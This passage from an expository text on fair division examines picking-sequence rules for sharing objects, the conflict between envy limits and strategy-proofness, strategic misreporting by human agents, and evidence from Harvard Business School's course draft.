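Maximizing the total can give the first agent both the widest choice and the most objects, as in the first row, where the total is only 0.2 points higher than the fair version's 37. When the goal is to maximize the expected value of the worst-off agent, there is always an optimal solution in which nobody gets fewer objects than someone who picks earlier. If a later agent had fewer, the two could swap the number of objects they get, and the lower of their two expected values would not fall.

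Having each agent make all their picks in one block reduces expected values only a little in these examples. With seven objects, the block-snake gives the three agents 12.25, 12.34 and 13.33 on average, so the constrained serial dictatorship lowers the worst-off agent's value by 2% and the group's total by 2.4%. With Ann, Ben and eight objects, the best such order is AAABBBBB, which lowers the worst-off agent's expected value by 7.6% and the total by 4.9% compared with the Thue–Morse order. The loss is larger if both agents have the same ranking. Ben then gets 15 instead of 18, and he envies Ann even though he has two more objects.

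The best numbers also depend on how steeply values fall. In another example from Bouveret and colleagues, two agents share five objects worth 50, 10, 4, 2 and 1. Their algorithm for the worst-off agent starts with no objects assigned and repeatedly gives one more to whoever currently expects least:

1. The first agent gets one object and expects 50.
2. The second agent gets one and expects 42, then a second one and expects 49.6, then a third and expects 52.4.
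3. The first agent now expects less, so the algorithm tries giving her a second object. Her expected value rises to 60, but the other agent's drops to 40.2.
4. The algorithm therefore returns to the best result so far and gives the last object to the second agent, who then expects 53.6.

One and four are the best numbers, because a single favourite is worth so much. With five agents, many objects and values that halve at each step, the last agent gets almost everything.

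Agents who pick late also need more objects when tastes are similar, because the earlier agents have taken what they want. A planner therefore needs a realistic estimate of how similar tastes are. From their ice-cream survey, Bouveret and colleagues estimate a similarity of 0.74, on a scale where 0 means independent tastes and 1 means identical ones. This is weak evidence because each person rated only 12 of 62 flavours, so on average fewer than two people rated any given pair. A pair rated by only one person counts as full agreement. Completely random tastes would have produced a score of about 0.65.

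## Manipulating rules with repeated turns

The comparisons of sequences so far assume that every agent takes her favourite remaining object at each turn. An agent can sometimes do better by taking a different object, but only if she will pick again later.

### Passing over what will still be there

Ann and Ben share four objects and pick in the order Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben. Ann ranks the objects a, b, c, d and Ben ranks them b, c, a, d.

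| Turn | Ann picks honestly | Ann takes b first |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | a | b |
| Ben | b | c |
| Ann | c | a |
| Ben | d | d |
| Ann's bundle | a, c | a, b |
| Ben's bundle | b, d | c, d |

Ann can leave object a until her second turn because Ben won't take it while b or c is available, but she has to take b first because Ben wants it most. The principle is to pass over an object that will still be there next turn and take one that won't. If a computer picks for the agents, Ann gets the same result by submitting the ranking b, a, c, d.

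The trick works only if Ann is right about Ben's ranking. Taking b first helps her under 4 of his 24 possible rankings and makes no difference under 12. Under the other 8, Ben takes a before she can pick it.

Hiding the order until everyone has submitted a ranking doesn't always remove the incentive to misreport. Chernulich and Yenmez give an example with five objects in which a draw decides between the sequences Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben, Ben and Ben, Ann, Ben, Ann, Ann. Ann ranks the objects a, b, c, d, e and Ben ranks them a, c, d, b, e. If Ann swaps b and c in her report, she still gets a and b when she picks first. When Ben picks first, she gets b, c and e instead of b, d and e. Against this ranking of Ben's, the lie never hurts her, whatever the probability of each sequence.

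### Why limiting envy conflicts with honesty

When agents take several objects, a rule is strategy-proof if reporting honestly always gives an agent a bundle that dominates any she could get by lying. A rule is weakly strategy-proof if no lie gives her a different bundle that dominates the one she gets by reporting honestly. The weak version is more lenient because it ignores lies that lead to a bundle she can't compare with the honest one from her ranking alone.

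Ann's lie violates even the weak version, since {a, b} dominates {a, c}. In November 2026, Chernulich and Yenmez showed that the same violation can occur in any sequence where another agent picks between two of an agent's turns. For some rankings, the agent can gain by taking a contested object first and her favourite later.

EF1 makes such gaps unavoidable because it requires the turns to come in rounds. If two agents each have at least two turns, the one who picks later in the first round picks between the other's first and second turns. So when at least two agents receive more than one object, no picking sequence that satisfies EF1 is even weakly strategy-proof, including round-robin, the snake, the Thue–Morse order and the block-snake. With two agents and three objects, the sequence Ann, Ben, Ben avoids this problem because only Ben gets more than one object and he takes both in a row.

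### Taking a whole quota at once

A picking sequence is strategy-proof only if each agent takes all her turns in a row. Such sequences are the constrained serial dictatorships described earlier, which many economists call quota serial dictatorships.

Chernulich and Yenmez prove that these are the only rules of any kind that are strategy-proof, non-bossy, neutral and non-wasteful. The argument builds on their characterization of picking sequences:

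1. Suppose Ann changes her report without moving anything above an object she receives. By strategy-proofness, her old bundle dominates her new one under her old ranking. It also does so under her new ranking, because nothing has moved above the objects in it.
2. Strategy-proofness also protects an agent whose true ranking is the new one, so the new bundle dominates the old one under that ranking. Each bundle dominates the other, so they must be the same.
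3. By non-bossiness, nobody else's bundle changes either. The rule therefore satisfies object-wise monotonicity, which, together with neutrality and non-wastefulness, makes it a fixed picking sequence.
4. Every sequence with a gap between an agent's turns is open to manipulation, so each agent must take all her turns in a row.

Related results use other assumptions about how agents compare bundles. Hosseini and Larson (2015), in *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems*, study agents with lexicographic preferences, who care above all about getting their favourite object, then their second favourite, and so on. They again obtain quota serial dictatorships, and find that without neutrality, the order may depend on what earlier agents took. Bouveret and colleagues cite a result of Pápai that if agents can have any preferences over bundles under which extra objects are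 welcome, a strategy-proof, non-bossy and efficient rule lets only the first agent take more than one object.

Strategy-proofness comes with envy. If the three fans who rank seven tickets alike pick in the order Ann, Ann, Ben, Ben, Cal, Cal, Cal, then Ben envies Ann even after either of her two tickets is removed.

This sequence does compensate Ann and Ben for getting fewer tickets than Cal, since neither would envy Cal if he lost any one of his. Chernulich and Yenmez prove that a weakly strategy-proof sequence provides this compensation exactly when the agents with smaller quotas pick first. Weak strategy-proofness is therefore compatible with compensation but conflicts with limiting envy between all pairs of agents.

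Hosseini and Larson show that with lexicographic preferences, a quota serial dictatorship in random order leaves no envy before the draw, whatever the quotas.

### Beyond picking sequences

The conflict also affects rules that aren't picking sequences, at least for two agents who add up the values of their objects. According to Chernulich and Yenmez, Amanatidis and colleagues proved in 2017 that no strategy-proof rule that assigns every object to two such agents satisfies EF1 when there are five or more objects.

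Such a rule exists for four objects. The planner divides the objects into two fixed pairs, {a, b} and {c, d}. Ann takes her preferred object from {a, b}, Ben takes his from {c, d}, and each also gets the object the other leaves. Neither can gain by lying, because each makes a single choice between two objects. The rule satisfies EF1 because each agent gets their preferred object from one of the pairs.

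This rule isn't neutral, since relabelling the objects changes which ones form a pair. Chernulich and Yenmez prove that neutrality rules out every such escape. If two agents each receive at least two objects, no non-wasteful and neutral rule can be both EF1 and weakly strategy-proof. With four objects, the proof is short:

1. When Ann and Ben report the same ranking, EF1 gives each of them one of the top two objects and one of the bottom two. By neutrality, who gets which place is the same for every shared ranking. Let Ann get the first and third, and Ben the second and fourth.
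2. Now let Ann rank the objects a, b, c, d and Ben rank them b, d, a, c. If Ann reported Ben's ranking, she would get its first and third objects, b and a, which are her two favourites. The rule must therefore give her a and b when she is honest, so Ben gets c and d.
3. If Ben reported Ann's ranking, he would get its second and fourth objects, b and d, which are his two favourites. So he gains by lying.

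The same argument works when Ann gets the first and fourth objects of a shared ranking, as in a snake order, and Ben ranks the objects b, c, d, a.

The argument doesn't extend to larger groups, because a third agent's report can affect how the others divide their objects. Chernulich and Yenmez give a rule for three agents and five objects that relies on this. Ann gets only her favourite object. The two objects she ranks next form one pool, from which Ben picks before Cal, and her last two form another, from which Cal picks before Ben. The rule is neutral, non-wasteful, strategy-proof and EF1. But it is bossy, because Ann's ranking of the four objects she doesn't receive determines the pools Ben and Cal pick from.

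It is an open question whether any neutral rule can do this when three or more agents each receive at least two objects. Coreno and Balbuzanov study rules that must work for every set of objects. They show that such a rule can't be both EF1 and weakly strategy-proof if it is dominance-efficient, or if it is non-wasteful and respects an order of the agents. They suspect that the same is true of every non-wasteful rule.

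#### Picking from separate pools

A planner who can accept some inefficiency can also use the mechanism in *Booster Draft Mechanism for Multi-Object Assignment* (Caspari, 2020), which adapts a way of dealing out cards in the game *Magic: The Gathering*. The planner divides the objects into pools, each with as many objects as there are agents. Every agent takes one object from each pool, and the picking order can differ between pools. Nobody can gain by lying, because a choice in one pool doesn't affect what is available in another.

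However, the pools can block useful trades. Let the pools be {a, b} and {c, d}, with Ann ranking the objects a, b, c, d and Ben ranking them c, d, a, b. If Ann picks first from {a, b} and Ben picks first from {c, d}, Ann gets a and d while Ben gets c and b. Both would gain if Ann traded d for Ben's b.

This problem disappears when agents are already limited to one object from each pool. Caspari's example is an economics department whose graduate students each had to teach one course in the autumn and one in the spring. In a simulation using the students' 2018 preferences, having them pick separately for each semester, in reverse order the second time, was both more efficient and fairer than the department's actual assignment. Shared tickets and inheritances usually have no such natural division.

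### How safe it is to be honest

An agent who knows nothing about the others has a good reason to pick honestly. Coreno and Balbuzanov prove that under round-robin, picking honestly maximizes the value an agent is guaranteed to receive, if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its objects. Chernulich and Yenmez extend this property, called maxmin strategy-proofness, to every fixed picking sequence.

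In the opening example, only two objects can be gone by Ann's second turn, so honesty guarantees her at least her first and third choices, a and c. No false ranking can guarantee her more, because she can't get both a and b if Ben shares her tastes. Her best possible result is a and b whether she lies or not. Chernulich and Yenmez show that honesty also gives the best possible result under any other fixed sequence. Picking sequences are therefore "not obviously manipulable", a standard that Troyan and Morrill proposed in 2020.

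This is reassuring for strangers, but less so for people who know one another. Ann's lie improves neither her worst result nor her best, but she gains from it if she knows that Ben ranks b first and c second. She doesn't need to know his exact ranking, because the lie works whenever he ranks b first and a third or fourth.

Another possible defence against manipulation is that finding the best lie can take a lot of computation. Hosseini and Larson describe the problem as easy only when there are two agents and the one who lies has additive or lexicographic preferences. If the value she puts on an object can depend on what else she gets, the problem is NP-complete even with two agents. But worst-case hardness doesn't ensure honest reporting, because an agent can gain from any lie that gets her a better result than the truth would.

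Such a lie can be very easy to find. *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2010) studies a draft for university courses with so many students that one student's report doesn't affect when courses fill up. A student who will take ten courses needs to know only which courses may fill up. She can start with her ten favourites and move those that may fill up ahead of those that never do, keeping her true order within each group. Budish and Cantillon prove that she never does worse this way than by being honest.

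They also identify two cases in which honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no student gains by lying if the others are honest. In one, all students have the same ranking, so the others want each course as much as she does. In the other, all the courses that fill up are equally popular and everyone prefers them to the rest. A student can exploit the difference between what she wants and what others want when their tastes agree only in part.

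### When everyone picks strategically

If Ben knows that Ann might take b first, he can try to outwit her too. With two agents who alternate and know each other's rankings, Kohler and Chandrasekaran found a simple way to work out the result in 1971. Austin (2015), in *Optimal Drafting in Professional Sports*, describes the method, which fills in the turns from last to first. Each turn gets the object that the *other* agent ranks lowest among those not yet placed. In the opening example:

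1. Ben's second turn gets d, which Ann ranks last.
2. Ann's second turn gets a, which Ben ranks below b and c.
3. Ben's first turn gets c, which Ann ranks below b.
4. Ann's first turn gets b.

This is the outcome Ann achieved by lying, and Ben can do nothing about it. With two agents, this method always produces a dominance-efficient result.

Manipulation may also preserve the limit on envy. Coreno and Balbuzanov cite a 2024 result by Amanatidis and colleagues about round-robin with any number of agents, each of whom values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. If each agent's report is a best reply to the others' and nobody randomizes, the allocation satisfies EF1 for the agents' true preferences. In the example, Ben would not envy Ann if b were removed from her bundle, because he prefers his c to her a.

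The guarantee doesn't protect Ben from Ann's lie, which still leaves him with c instead of b. It also assumes that agents have settled on reports that are best replies to one another, and people who divide things only once have little chance to do that. Chernulich and Yenmez leave open whether the fairness guarantees of the block-snake survive strategic picking.

#### A sports draft in which every team loses

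With three or more agents, strategic picking can leave everyone worse off. Steven Brams and Philip Straffin gave an example in 1979, which Austin retells. Teams A, B and C pick six players over two rounds, in the same order each round. The teams know one another's rankings and make no deals.

| Team | Ranking of players | Gets with honest picks | Gets with strategic picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
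| B | 5, 6, 2, 1, 4, 3 | 5, 6 | 5, 2 |
| C | 3, 6, 5, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 6, 4 |

Each team ends up with one player it likes less than the one it would have had. The trouble starts with the last team and works forward:

- If A takes 1 and B takes 5, C can safely pass over 3, because A will want 2 next and B likes 3 least. C therefore takes 6 and comes back for 3, which leaves B with 5 and 4.
- B can do better by taking 2 first and coming back for 5. C then gets 3 and 6, and A gets only 1 and 4.
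- A can do better by taking 3 first and coming back for 1. B then takes 5, C takes 6, and the second round gives 1 to A, 2 to B and 4 to C.

Brams and Straffin compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Here, the other teams can exploit a team that picks honestly.

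Teams can undo the damage by trading afterwards. If A sends player 3 to C, C sends 6 to B and B sends 2 to A, they all get the players they would have had with honest picks. Changing the order also works, because each team's best strategy leads to the honest outcome if B picks first, C second and A third. Team A therefore does better by picking last than by picking first, so a league that gives its weakest team the first pick to help it can leave that team worse off.

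### Harvard Business School's course draft

Evidence on how people behave in a real draft is rare, because it requires knowing what they want as well as what they report. Budish and Cantillon had both for Harvard Business School, which had allocated elective courses by a snake draft since the mid-1990s. About 900 second-year students took ten courses each, and a computer picked for them from the rankings they submitted. The data cover the academic year 2005–06:

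- In early May, 460 students answered a voluntary poll about their five favourite courses.
- In mid-May, all the students took part in a trial run. The school then told them which courses had filled up and by how much each was oversubscribed.
- In July, 916 students submitted the rankings that the school used.
- In January, after the school had allocated the courses, 163 students ranked their true favourites for the researchers.

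Budish and Cantillon treat the May poll as honest and compare it with the July rankings. They tested whether demand for each of 83 courses had changed:

| Result of the trial run | Courses | Lower in July than in May | Higher in July than in May | Lower in January than in May | Higher in January than in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places left | 47 | 26 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Full, less than twice oversubscribed | 24 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
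| At least twice oversubscribed | 12 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

Demand for 41 courses changed between May and July, and the changes are consistent with manipulation. Students moved crowded courses up their lists and moved down courses they could get later. If they had simply learned more about the courses, the changes should have lasted until January, but by then demand differed from May for only 13 courses.

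The comparison with January is imperfect because few students answered that poll, which makes changes harder to detect, and because four of the 12 most crowded courses were still more popular in January than in May. Some of the changes in July may therefore reflect a real change in taste. But it is hard to see why students would have lost interest in so many of the unpopular courses in July and regained it by January.

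Budish and Cantillon tested whether individual students avoided ranking a course that might fill up below one that never did, unless they had a strategic reason to. Of the 456 students who took part in both May and July, 82.2% passed. Most students therefore avoided the obvious mistake of wasting an early turn, but the figure doesn't measure how many lied, because a student whose favourites all fill up can pass with an honest ranking. Many of those who failed had dropped a course from their list, so they had probably changed their minds.

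#### What the lying cost

To estimate the effect on students, Budish and Cantillon constructed an honest ranking for each of the 456 by putting the five favourites from May first and keeping the other courses in their July order. This probably understates the manipulation, since it treats the July order below the top five as honest. They then compared the draft under honest rankings, the draft under the July rankings and random serial dictatorship, in which each student takes all ten courses in one turn.

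| | Draft, honest rankings | Draft, actual rankings | Random serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get their favourite course | 83% | 60% | 47% |
| Average rank of a student's ten courses (5.5 is the best possible) | 7.76 | 8.35 | 8.94 |

Manipulation makes popular courses fill up sooner, which hurts students who really want them. It also leads some students to pass over a course they like and then miss it. After the draft, students could typically have made trades that benefited everyone involved, and these trades would have included 84% of students and 15% of course places. Rankings alone were enough to show that nearly half of the students were worse off than if everyone had been honest, and that 5% were better off. Whether the rest were better or worse off depends on how much they valued each course.

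The school can't make students honest under this draft, so it is more useful to compare the draft with random serial dictatorship. Budish and Cantillon find that a large majority of students would prefer the draft even though students lie under it, whether they care about the average rank of their courses or have lexicographic preferences.

They trace the poor result of random serial dictatorship to what they call callousness, meaning that a student who picks early takes her tenth choice even if it is someone else's first. Suppose Ann ranks four objects a, b, c, d, Ben ranks them b, a, c, d, and each takes two. If they take both objects in one turn, whoever goes first gets a and b, so each has only a 1/2 chance of their favourite. In a snake, each gets their favourite for certain. With values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average per agent is 5 when they pick in one turn and 5.5 in a snake, so the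 snake does better even for agents who don't mind risk.

Giving later agents more objects would reduce this problem, but that isn't possible at a school where everyone takes ten courses. In their 2012 article of the same title, the published version of this study, Budish and Cantillon again find that the draft does better than its strategy-proof alternative. They also propose a new draft procedure that reduces the harm from manipulation.
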